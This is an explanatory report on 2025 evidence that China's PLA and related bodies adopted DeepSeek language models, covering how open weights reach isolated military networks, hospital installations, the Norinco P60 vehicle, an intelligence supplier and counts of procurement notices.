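# Reported use of DeepSeek models by China's People's Liberation Army in 2025

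## How DeepSeek's models can reach military computers

In 2025, news reports, procurement notices and company statements indicated that hospitals, units and suppliers of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adopted language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Observers disagree about how much of this was actual use rather than plans and orders, and about whether DeepSeek itself was involved.

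A large language model is an AI system trained on a great deal of text to answer questions and write text or code. DeepSeek, a privately owned company in the eastern city of Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The company explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its engineers started from V3's base model, had it attempt problems in mathematics, code and logic 16 times each, and rewarded the attempts that reached the right result. The company put the cost of this extra training at about $294,000 in rented computing time. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place with models from OpenAI and Google in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on anonymous answers. DeepSeek has since moved on to a fourth generation, but the records from 2025 concern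 V3, R1 and models derived from them.

The PLA and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary police force, both answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, but they are separate forces. A People's Armed Police unit's use of a DeepSeek model is therefore not an example of PLA use.

### From published weights to an isolated network

Training a language model sets the values of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Many AI companies keep these numbers on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so their models can't be used on networks that hold military secrets. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and it posted the R1 series on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the files, including for military purposes. DeepSeek also gave up control over what others do with the files. The company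 warns in the R1 paper that further training by others could undo the model's safety protections, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise makes downstream users responsible for enforcing safety.

A contractor then downloads the files, which requires no payment or contract with DeepSeek. One copy can serve any number of customers. No public register lists who has downloaded the files.

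The next step is to adapt the model to the buyer's own documents. The simpler method leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search program finds relevant passages in documents such as maintenance manuals and adds them to the question before the model answers. According to DeepSeek, R1 as first released could not operate a search engine itself, so the contractor has to supply that program. Some of what a military buyer pays for under the name "DeepSeek" is therefore likely to be software that DeepSeek did not make.

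The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the contractor trains the model further on examples from the buyer's field. A common shortcut, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A table of numbers in the model with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million values. LoRA can express the correction to it as the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 values, or 0.8 percent as many. Training fewer values requires less hardware. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter relative of R1 as feasible to fine-tune on a single graphics processor. Outsiders have also built new models from DeepSeek's weights, such as the "Chimera" variants in *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

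Public records identify buyers and contractors around this stage, if at all. Procurement notices list what military buyers want, and award notices name the suppliers they chose. Universities and defence firms appear instead in patents and research papers.

The contractor installs the adapted model on servers with specialised AI chips, usually from Huawei or the American company Nvidia. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes one PLA supplier, Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, that builds mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips and advertises its Chinese components. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA relied more on contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not independently confirm this.

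Reuters' own search of patents from the previous two years points to a slower change. Academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and at seven universities with a history of defence research cited Nvidia's A100 chip in 35 applications and Huawei's Ascend in 15. The United States has banned exports of the A100 to China since September 2022, and Reuters could not tell whether the institutions had bought theirs before then. The patents describe laboratory machines, so they are weak evidence about the servers in hospitals or headquarters.

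Finally, the contractor or the buyer's own staff connect the server to an internal network that has no internet connection. New files have to arrive by a controlled route, such as a disk that someone carries into the building. Questions and answers stay on the network, so DeepSeek receives no data. The training text for V3's base model, on which R1 is also built, ends in July 2024. Because the model is offline, any later information has to come from the buyer's documents. This step leaves a public record only when the institution announces it.

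### How large a machine the models need

A unit that wants to run a model on its own servers has to keep all the model's parameters in fast memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can round the parameters to 4 bits, which reduces this to about 35 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

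| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of R1 | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Mid-sized version of R1 | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Large version of R1 | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Full R1, or V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

These figures cover only the weights, and each active conversation takes more memory. The larger A100 has 80 GB of memory, so one chip can hold the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and two can hold it at 16 bits. The full R1, even at 8 bits, does not fit on a server with eight of these chips, which have 640 GB in total.

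The full model is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many blocks of which only a few work at a time. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router picks 8 of 256 blocks, so only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are used. This saves computation but very little memory, because the next token may need different blocks. Cheung and Lau report the view of authors at a PLA artillery academy that R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles, and the judgement that the "more compact" V3 would suit them better. V3 answers faster because it skips the long reasoning, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts it at 671 billion parameters, the same as R1, and only much smaller models could fit on a drone.

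DeepSeek made such models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command reported adopting the 70-billion-parameter version in 2025. According to the R1 paper, DeepSeek started that version from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from the American company Meta. DeepSeek trained it for two or three passes over about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of them were worked solutions by an intermediate version of R1, filtered for correct answers. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation.

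The 70-billion-parameter version is therefore only partly a domestic model. Its style of reasoning comes from DeepSeek, but its architecture, its size and most of its knowledge come from Meta. In one respect this hardly matters to a military buyer, because the files are stored on the buyer's own disks and Meta cannot switch them off. But it does mean that the hospital example does not prove the PLA has replaced American models with Chinese ones.

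According to the same list in the R1 paper, the 8-billion-parameter version is based on Llama, and the versions with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters are based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A tally of tenders by brand will count a 32-billion-parameter "DeepSeek" as DeepSeek's, although Alibaba built most of it. Even specialists mix up the base models; *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* wrongly identifies Qwen as the base of the 8-billion-parameter model. The full R1 is a Chinese design, but DeepSeek trained it on 512 H800 chips from the American company Nvidia.

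By mid-2025 DeepSeek had published six full-size models based on the V3 design, as well as these six small ones. A notice requesting "DeepSeek" without a version could refer to any of these dozen models, from one that runs on a laptop to one too large for a single server.

### The stages of adoption

News accounts often use "adopted" or "deployed" for anything from a sentence in a patent to a machine that staff use every day. The following scale separates the cases:

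1. Named in a document: a paper, patent, brochure or plan mentions the model.
2. Ordered: a military buyer publishes a notice asking for it.
3. Contract awarded: the buyer names a supplier.
4. Installed: the model runs on the buyer's machines.
5. In regular use: staff turn to it in their ordinary work.
6. Relied on in operations: commanders or crews depend on it for military tasks and would have to change how they work without it.

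Evidence that one stage happened does not show that the next one did. Reuters cautions that patents need not describe working technology and that it could not establish whether all the products in its review existed. Buyers can cancel orders, and users can abandon a system soon after it is delivered.

Open weights also let a unit skip stages. A technically able officer with a suitable server can install R1 without a tender or a contract, so counts of notices may miss some use even as they overstate it elsewhere. Secrecy can also hide use, since the PLA has reason to publish an order for office software but not to publish how a command post plans a strike. The lack of evidence for the sixth stage is therefore only weak evidence against it. Cheung and Lau, who are more impressed than most by the trend, still called adoption "nascent" in October 2025 and wrote that some pilots were under way.

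### Whether DeepSeek helped

A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters in October 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. Reuters published no supporting evidence with the statement. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, but we can infer little from that, because a denial could look disloyal in China and a confirmation could lead to foreign sanctions.

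The same article also cites a dozen PLA tenders from 2025, seen by Reuters, that indicated use of DeepSeek's models. The tenders show what military buyers wanted, but they would probably look the same whether or not DeepSeek helped the military, because a contractor can download and install the models without contacting the company. Military use is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek helped.

Evidence that DeepSeek worked directly with the PLA would be an award notice with DeepSeek as the supplier, its engineers at a military site, or a version of the weights that it made for the PLA and never published. 100 Trust, the supplier that Cheung and Lau describe at most length, sells hardware. DeepSeek could still have advised the PLA in private while publishing its models, and the State Department may know of dealings that it has not made public. "Support" could also mean only publishing weights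 that the PLA then used, but by that definition Meta supported the PLA too, because the 70-billion-parameter version is built on its Llama model.

The US Department of Homeland Security has since barred federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and ordered them to remove any they have, including other companies' products built on its models. The order is dated July 2026 and became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the department's reasons, which are that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese authorities could obtain American users' data from them, and that the models may contain malware or other security flaws. The quoted reasons do not include support for the PLA. In *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, Chan (2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson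 Mao Ning accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, told Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, that the order could keep the models out of federal agencies but not contain their spread, because anyone can deploy them independently.

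## Hospitals, police units and defence firms that reported using DeepSeek

On 23 March 2025 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that military hospitals, the People's Armed Police and defence mobilisation bodies had adopted DeepSeek's models. Much of the report relied on what these organisations had published about themselves.

### Military hospitals

The most specific claim came from the general hospital of the Central Theatre Command, which is responsible for defending Beijing. Daily Excelsior's *China's PLA deploys AI tool 'DeepSeek' in military hospitals, non-combat functions*, a summary of the report by the Indian news agency PTI, describes an announcement earlier that month that the hospital had authorised the "embedded deployment" of R1-70B, the 70-billion-parameter version built on Meta's Llama. The model would suggest treatment plans to doctors, and all patient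 data would stay on local servers. "Embedded" probably means that doctors reach the model through software they already use, such as the patient record system.

The model was probably already running, because the hospital described how it stored and processed the data as well as authorising the system. Authorisation alone would not show that the system had been installed. This case is therefore classed as "installed". The reported parts of the announcement do not show how many doctors consulted the model or how often, so they do not establish regular use.

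The claim changed as others repeated it. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, attributes the statement to the Central Theatre Command itself and describes DeepSeek as helping to "produce data storage plans". That phrase looks like a garbled version of the hospital's assurance that data stayed on its own servers.

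The South China Morning Post also listed the PLA General Hospital in Beijing, known as 301 Hospital, which treats senior officials and officers. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail, drawn from hospitals' posts on the messaging service WeChat from 20 January to 20 March 2025. It covers the top 20 hospitals in a national ranking by Fudan University and ten early adopters elsewhere. Its entry for 301 Hospital describes R1 running on Huawei's Ascend chips, with a rule that data must remain inside the hospital. Staff used a program called MaxKB to build a local knowledge base for the model to draw on. This too counts as "installed", though the entry does not give the model's size. The entry also does not mention patient records, so the knowledge base may hold only textbooks and guidelines.

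The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military* reported, citing the state newspaper Global Times, that hospitals across China, including 301 Hospital, had built DeepSeek into their electronic inpatient records. This closely matches an account of a civilian hospital in Fujian Daily's *福医二院正式接入DeepSeek*, in which an engineer at the Second Affiliated Hospital of Fujian Medical University says DeepSeek works mainly in the inpatient record system. The doctor writes a treatment plan, and the model lists its strengths and weaknesses, fills gaps and points out possible errors in the record. The Independent may have attributed one hospital's use of DeepSeek to others.

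The study by Lv and colleagues lists two more military hospitals. Xinqiao Hospital, part of the PLA's Army Medical University, reported running the 70-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of R1 on its own machines. Staff could use them for medical questions, case analysis, medical documents and office work. For Xijing Hospital, part of the Air Force Medical University, the study lists the model, method and features as "unknown", although one of the study's authors belongs to Xijing's urology department. The researchers relied on public posts, so "unknown" means only that they found no usable post.

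Chambers' legal guide *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) states that Xijing worked "in collaboration with the AI developer DeepSeek" on an assistant that helps with documentation and diagnosis. If this is literally true, DeepSeek worked directly with a PLA institution, which would be evidence that the company helped the military. But "collaboration" can be used loosely in this field. Lv and colleagues write that Peking University First Hospital "collaborates with Qwen-Plus", an Alibaba model, and seem to mean only that the hospital uses it. The single sentence in the legal guide is not enough to establish whether DeepSeek itself was involved.

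Papers by PLA hospital staff would be better evidence than press coverage if they described how doctors used a particular installation, but the two relevant papers are surveys. One is by Lv and colleagues. The other, *Large-scale Local Deployment of DeepSeek-R1 in Pilot Hospitals in China* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), is a nationwide survey posted in May 2025 and has a medical engineer at the PLA General Hospital as a co-author. This shows that someone at the hospital was studying how R1 spread, but not that the hospital's doctors relied on it.

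### What civilian hospitals were doing

Civilian hospitals were installing the same models at the same time. Chen and Miao (2025), in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*, counted nearly 90 large hospitals with DeepSeek by April 2025. The fullest account is *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, a December 2025 review by Jiang, Wang and colleagues. They searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals in May 2025 and again in late June, leaving out hospitals that only planned to use DeepSeek. A second researcher checked all the coding.

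Researchers found 58 deployments of DeepSeek in 48 hospitals. The first was at a hospital of Sun Yat-sen University on 10 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release. Thirty-three hospitals had deployed DeepSeek by 10 March. In 37 of the 58 cases the hospital reported running the model privately, and in the other 21 it did not disclose how it ran the model. The most common purpose was help with diagnosis (35 cases), followed by medical records (29), appointments (28) and recommendations on treatment or medication (23).

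The ranking probably includes a few military hospitals, because the PLA General Hospital is in Fudan's top 20. But the great majority of the hospitals are civilian, and they normally kept their data on site. Lv and colleagues attribute this partly to policy requirements and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from patient records.

The table lists military and civilian hospitals. The first row comes from the hospital's announcement and the others from Lv and colleagues. All seven hospitals reported deploying DeepSeek locally.

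| Hospital | Run by | Version of R1 | Reported uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hospital of the Central Theatre Command | PLA | 70 billion | Treatment suggestions |
| PLA General Hospital (301) | PLA | Not given | Local knowledge base |
| Xinqiao Hospital | PLA | 70 and 32 billion | Medical questions, case analysis, documents, office work |
| Chongqing University Three Gorges Hospital | Civilian | 70 billion | Disease analysis, reading reports, treatment recommendations |
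| Rongxian Second People's Hospital | Civilian | 70 billion | Decision support, treatment plans, checking records |
| First Hospital of China Medical University | Civilian | Not given | Case discussions, records, diagnostic support |
| First Hospital of Hebei Medical University | Civilian | 671 billion | Diagnosis, records, office work |

On this evidence, civilian hospitals did everything with DeepSeek that military hospitals did. Rongxian's hospital is in the second of China's three tiers, yet it ran a model of the same size as the Central Theatre Command's hospital, for much the same purpose. The First Hospital of China Medical University used Huawei's Ascend chips, as 301 Hospital did. Some civilian hospitals had larger models. Peking University Third Hospital announced that it had connected both the full R1 and a distilled version to its medical systems. The cost was also modest. Lv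 and colleagues estimate that the 70-billion-parameter version costs 400,000 to 1 million yuan a year to run, or roughly $55,000 to $140,000.

A PLA hospital that installs R1 is therefore doing what other Chinese hospitals do, and we don't need a military programme to explain it. The installations still provide a little evidence about the military's attitude to DeepSeek, because they show that PLA institutions were willing to run the model on internal machines. 301 Hospital did so under a rule that no data leave the building.

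The review also casts doubt on the quality claims of both kinds of hospital. In 21 of the 58 announcements, hospitals reported testing the model before use. They gave results in 13 and never explained how they ran the tests. Hospitals put the accuracy of diagnoses at 90 to 100 percent, while published studies that compared the model's diagnoses with known correct answers found 62 to 88.9 percent. The ranges are not directly comparable, because the studies tested DeepSeek's models on other tasks and mostly on simulated cases, and none tested a hospital's own installation. But hospitals had reason to publish flattering numbers, and only five announcements mentioned any risk. According to The Wire China, a group of Chinese scholars warned in the Journal of the American Medical Association that the adoption of DeepSeek in medicine had been "too fast, too soon".

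### Whether hospitals are a trial run

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the South China Morning Post that hospitals and training programmes offer the PLA a "controlled environment for experimentation". The PLA could deal with technical and operational problems there before using the models for more sensitive and dangerous work. Bresnick also said that a model as advanced as R1 might help with military decision-making, a use that the PLA has long discussed.

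A command post would need some of the skills that technicians at 301 Hospital learn, such as how to run a large model on Ascend chips, keep it off the internet and control who can query it. In a hospital, a doctor can reject a bad suggestion from the model before it reaches the patient.

The medical results would carry over to combat much less. A model that drafts good discharge notes might still misjudge an enemy's movements, and a hospital has no opponent trying to deceive it. Hospitals also had their own reasons to install DeepSeek, as the speed of civilian adoption shows. Bresnick described what the PLA could do, but the public announcements contain no plan to collect the hospitals' findings and pass them to combat units. Without evidence of such a plan, it is plausible that combat units would benefit from the hospitals' work, but unproven that this was a motive for installing DeepSeek.

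Other commentary at the time went beyond the evidence. Fu Qianshao, a Chinese military analyst, told the newspaper that combat uses of DeepSeek "cannot be ruled out", which is true but does not show whether any exist. In February the state-run Guangming Daily had credited DeepSeek with an "increasingly crucial role" in bringing AI into the military and with the ability to process battlefield data in real time. These claims describe what the model can do, so they count only as "named in a document". The FDD brief treated them as a sign that senior commanders "may be planning" to use DeepSeek to command operations.

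### Police and mobilisation offices

The political work department of the People's Armed Police in Hainan, a southern island province, described on its official media account how soldiers turned to DeepSeek for help with anxiety and for an exercise plan. Daily Excelsior reports that some units had begun using DeepSeek for daily physical training and psychological counselling.

This is a claim of actual use, but it is hard to place on the scale because the soldiers may not have needed to install the model. PTI calls the tool an "app". If the soldiers used DeepSeek's public app on their phones, their questions went over the internet to the company's servers, which makes the case very different from a hospital's isolated machine. Political work departments are responsible for morale and publicity, so their job includes promoting upbeat stories about young soldiers and a famous Chinese product.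 One example also cannot show that a whole unit used the model regularly, and the People's Armed Police is not part of the PLA.

The mobilisation bodies prepare civilian resources for war and emergencies. According to FDD, the National Defence Mobilisation Office in Nanjing published a manual on using DeepSeek for non-combat tasks, including helping to plan emergency evacuations. The office is a department of the city government and is separate from the Central Military Commission's mobilisation department, which belongs to the armed forces. The manual shows only that someone thought the model could help, so this case is classed as "named in a document". A higher classification would require a real evacuation plan drafted with the model.

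Ordinary police are a third group, under the Ministry of Public Security and outside the armed forces. Cheung and Lau describe police trials in which DeepSeek combines case data, writes incident reports and advises officers on the street. They judge most of these to be pilots and write that the police use DeepSeek mainly to draft documents and for other basic tasks. For the claim about basic tasks, they cite Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State*, published in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. The book can support their remark that Chinese policing still depends on large numbers of people, but it can hardly support a claim about how officers used DeepSeek in 2025.

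The authorities' openness about such use was new. FDD contrasts it with the Communist Party's earlier attempts to censor reports that the PLA had used Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. DeepSeek had become a source of national pride, and being associated with it was now good publicity. That makes announcements more frequent, so a rise in announcements from 2024 to 2025 may overstate the rise in use.

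### The Norinco P60

Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a vehicle called the P60 in February 2025. The Reuters article carried by The Jerusalem Post describes it as "powered by DeepSeek" and able to perform combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. Party officials promoted it as an early example of China using AI to catch up with the United States.

The Independent reports that Chongqing Landship Information Technology, a supplier of autonomous-driving systems, announced that it had deployed DeepSeek in the vehicle displayed at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. In a white paper, also reported by The Independent, the company promised that DeepSeek could advise commanders and pick out military targets in satellite images.

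R1 and V3 accept only text, so neither can do the second of these tasks alone. DeepSeek has published separate, smaller models that handle images. Doing what the white paper describes would require one of those models or another company's software.

The same limit makes it unlikely that R1 or V3 steers the P60. Driving software has to turn readings from cameras and other sensors into wheel movements many times a second. If the vehicle's computer produced 20 tokens a second, a model that generated 200 tokens of reasoning before a command to brake would take 10 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the vehicle would travel almost 140 metres in that time.

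A language model could more plausibly turn an operator's spoken order into a list of steps for the driving software. If the order was to take supplies to a checkpoint and wait there, the model could pass on the destination, the route restrictions and the instruction to stop. It could also report the vehicle's condition in plain language. Landship's engineers might have used DeepSeek only during development, to write code or invent test situations. Any of these uses would make "powered by DeepSeek" loosely true.

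The full R1 would not fit on a computer inside the P60, so the vehicle would almost certainly run one of the small versions. Otherwise it would have to connect to a distant server by radio, and an enemy could jam the connection. The dates also suggest a modest addition. R1 came out on 20 January, about a month before the fair, which is enough time to add a language interface to an existing vehicle but very little to rebuild and test the way it drives. Landship could have started with V3 in December, but that would have given it only a few more weeks.

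Norinco wanted foreign buyers, Landship wanted customers for its software, and the officials wanted a success story. If Landship's statement is accurate, DeepSeek was installed in a display vehicle. The announcement does not identify the PLA as a buyer, so it does not show that the PLA had begun to adopt DeepSeek.

### An aircraft designer and an intelligence supplier

Cheung and Lau cite a May 2025 interview with a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, part of the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC). The designer, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential to provide new methods for aeronautical research.

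This comes closer to "in regular use" than most of the other announcements, since the head of a team described its current work. But the designer did not specify what the team used the model for, which could be anything from summarising articles to checking calculations, and praised the model's potential. DeepSeek cannot have contributed to the original designs of the J-15 and J-35, because both aircraft flew years before R1 existed. The designer also risked little by praising a celebrated Chinese product in the state media. AVIC supplies the PLA but is not part of it, so the case shows use in the defence industry, not in the armed forces.

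TRS Information Technology, a data company founded in 1993, has the most direct claim of any company to have supplied the PLA. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the American security company Recorded Future, traces the claim through TRS's own publications. TRS launched a language model called Tuotian in June 2023. According to its annual report for 2024, it switched Tuotian to a DeepSeek model in April 2024, nine months before DeepSeek released R1. It then built nine specialised versions, including one for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news sites and social media. That version searches for information, answers questions, follows targets and compiles reports.

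The annual report indicates that the firm's customers included the PLA's National Defence University, its National University of Defense Technology and "multiple defense departments". If the report is accurate, PLA institutions had obtained a tool based on DeepSeek, which would count as at least "contract awarded" and probably "installed". Some PLA users would also have had DeepSeek's technology before most of them had heard of the company, since the switch came before its sudden fame in January 2025.

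However, TRS published the annual report in April 2025, when a long association with DeepSeek was attractive to investors. The report is more trustworthy than a brochure because a listed company risks penalties for false statements in it, but the company can still choose flattering words. TRS reported only 25 million yuan (about $3.4 million) in revenue from its whole open-source intelligence business in 2024. It also reported 90 new defence customers. These figures cover more than the DeepSeek-based tool, and it is unclear how many of the new customers bought it.

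In a March 2025 press release, TRS described adding R1 to Tuotian and building a model for strategic simulation, which it promoted for predicting how international crises escalate and for planning joint operations. The release is weaker evidence of military use because it advertises possible uses and does not show that the military used the product.

Haver did not try to verify the companies' technical claims and warns that sellers of such tools have an incentive to exaggerate their effectiveness and play down their faults. Haver still judges it likely that the PLA was using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work, but bases that judgement on TRS's claim to have supplied the tool. The evidence includes no account from either university of using it.

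## What the military's procurement notices show

Hospitals and companies often have something to gain from announcing that they use DeepSeek. Military procurement notices are harder to dismiss as publicity, because buyers write them for firms that will have to deliver what they describe. But a notice shows only what a buyer wanted to purchase, and the published counts of such notices are much less precise than they look.

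### From request to award

A purchase becomes public when a PLA unit, academy or laboratory posts a request describing what it wants. Companies bid, and the buyer chooses one and publishes an award notice. If the buyer deals with a single company from the start, it publishes a sole-source announcement instead. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 award notices and sole-source announcements for AI-related purchases in 2023 and 2024. Each describes the product or service and names the winner. About three-quarters give the price, and most list up to three bidders.

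The requests describe the product in more detail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which like the award study comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. According to the paper, the PLA publishes requests to attract bidders, especially companies that have not worked with it before. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

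Neither collection includes classified documents. McFaul and colleagues also note that a company that does well on a public contract may get later work by invitation or without competition. A DeepSeek system that impressed its first buyer could therefore disappear from the public record as it became more important.

The procurement notices also omit deliveries and cancellations. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them. CSET's award data leave out medical purchases, so a military hospital's DeepSeek server would not appear there.

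### Three counts of DeepSeek notices

The earliest count is in Haver's study for Recorded Future, published on 17 June 2025. By late May the company's researchers had found over 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement documents from the PLA and the defence industry. The oldest document dated from February, the month after R1's release, and most came from March, April and May. Haver acknowledges that the total includes repeated references to the same documents but does not give the number of separate documents.

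In late October Cheung and Lau reported "dozens of distinct procurement documents" from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. According to Reuters, Cheung had analysed several hundred tenders from the PLA's procurement network. That figure covers all the tenders Cheung read, not just those that mentioned DeepSeek. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a repost of an article by the policy analyst Charles Sun in The Diplomat, mistakenly credits the Jamestown Foundation with examining hundreds of "DeepSeek-specific" tenders.

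In a third count, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown had given Reuters its findings before publishing them, but Reuters could not verify all of the tenders Jamestown had used.

| Count | What was counted | Buyers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haver | References, including repeats | PLA and defence industry | February to late May 2025 | Over 150 |
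| Cheung and Lau | Distinct documents | Buyers on the PLA's procurement network | About late April to late October 2025 | Dozens |
| Reuters | Tenders | PLA entities | 2025, up to October | A dozen |

The two counts use different units, which alone could explain much of the difference. If one purchase produced a request, a corrected request and an award notice, and each document turned up twice in a search, that purchase would account for six references. At this hypothetical ratio, 150 references would come from 25 purchases. Haver also included defence companies. Reuters was searching patents and research papers as well as tenders, and did not present its dozen as a complete count. Some notices may also have disappeared before Reuters looked, since the requests in CSET's collection are no longer online.

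Adding the three results together would count some purchases two or three times. The periods covered by Haver and Jamestown overlap by about a month, and Reuters' period includes both. Removing the duplicates would require the full list of documents behind each result, and none of the three has published one. Recorded Future keeps its source documents private, and Cheung and Lau cite only the procurement portal.

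DeepSeek was the most requested brand in all the counts of the notices. Haver found significantly more references to DeepSeek than to Qwen or to ChatGLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek's lead over Qwen is partly due to naming, because several small versions of DeepSeek's R1 are built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

Jamestown told Reuters that DeepSeek notices accelerated throughout 2025, but it published no monthly figures from which to calculate a rate. DeepSeek was little known before January 2025, so any count of notices naming it will start near zero and rise. The PLA was interested in language models before then. Haver's team saw hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, mostly from late 2023 onwards, and *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) mentions an October 2024 notice for Zhipu's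 models. Some of the DeepSeek notices probably replaced requests for other models rather than adding new demand.

### The US official's figure

On 23 June 2025, six days after Haver's study came out, a US official gave a very similar figure in Reuters' *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says* (2025). The official said DeepSeek was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and of entities affiliated with the defence industry, according to the article as reproduced in NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. Reuters could not verify the data.

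The official's figure is probably Haver's. The threshold and the combination of buyers are the same. The official also counted references, an odd unit for anyone who had compiled a list of purchases. Government analysts may have run their own search, or they and Recorded Future may have drawn on the same commercial database, but even a shared database would give us only one count. Without a method or a list of documents from the US government, the official's figure adds nothing to Haver's.

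The official added that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. The 150 references can't support that claim, because contractors can install the models without DeepSeek's involvement.

### DeepSeek's share of military purchases

Cheung and Lau write that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, it would post about 4.5 million in six months. Even if the "dozens" of DeepSeek notices numbered 100, they would be about one in 45,000.

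There is reason to doubt the article's figure of 25,000 new notices a day, which it does not explain. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on over 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020, or a little over 400 a day. Datenna may well have missed many notices, but if the article's figure is right, it missed about 98 percent of them. Perhaps the larger figure includes corrections and minor announcements that Datenna leaves out, or is the number of notices on display at one time.

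AI-related purchases are a fairer base for comparison than the total, which includes requests for things like boots and roof repairs that nobody would expect to mention DeepSeek. CSET's 2,857 award notices come to about 119 a month over two years, but the true average was higher because a set of notices from January to April 2023 is missing. For May to December, when the data are better, McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024, or about 130 and 156 a month, a rise of 20 percent. The study gives the rise as 16 percent, apparently because the researchers divided by the later year's figure.

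There were about 375 requests a month, or roughly three for every award notice. Some requests probably never led to a contract, but the gap doesn't show that two-thirds failed. Some of it comes from the missing notices, and buyers may have awarded some contracts without publishing the result.

The table shows how much the choice of base matters. Every row assumes 100 DeepSeek notices in six months. The last row also assumes that the PLA issued AI-related requests in 2025 at the same rate as in 2023 and 2024.

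| Base | Notices in six months | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|---|
| All notices, at Jamestown's rate | 4.5 million | 1 in 45,000 |
| All notices, at Datenna's rate | About 75,000 | 1 in 750 |
| AI-related requests, at CSET's rate | About 2,250 | 1 in 23 |

DeepSeek may have appeared in about 4 percent of AI-related requests, or 2 percent if "dozens" means 50. If the PLA was buying more AI in 2025 than before, the share was smaller. Jamestown's documents also include some award notices, which would lower the share slightly more.

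CSET defines AI broadly enough to include drones, virtual-reality equipment and data-processing systems. DeepSeek's share of language-model purchases must have been much larger than its share of all AI purchases, but no one has published the total number of language-model purchases needed to calculate it. The total for AI also depends heavily on the definition used. Datenna flagged only 1,617 tenders by searching for the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence", while CSET used hundreds of search terms and then had a language model check the results.

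### The companies that won the contracts

According to Cheung and Lau, private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. They suggest that private firms respond faster to changes in the market than state-owned ones. The version of their article in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (2025) lists five of the winners:

| Company | Project |
|---|---|
| Shanghai Longjing Technology | Chinese-made all-in-one system for large AI models |
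| Zhejiang Hengda Network Engineering | High-performance server, with on-site installation of Chinese-made AI models for particular industries |
| Hubei Zhongke Network Technology | Server for large language models |
| Shenzhen Xunfang Technology | Integrated server for training and running AI |
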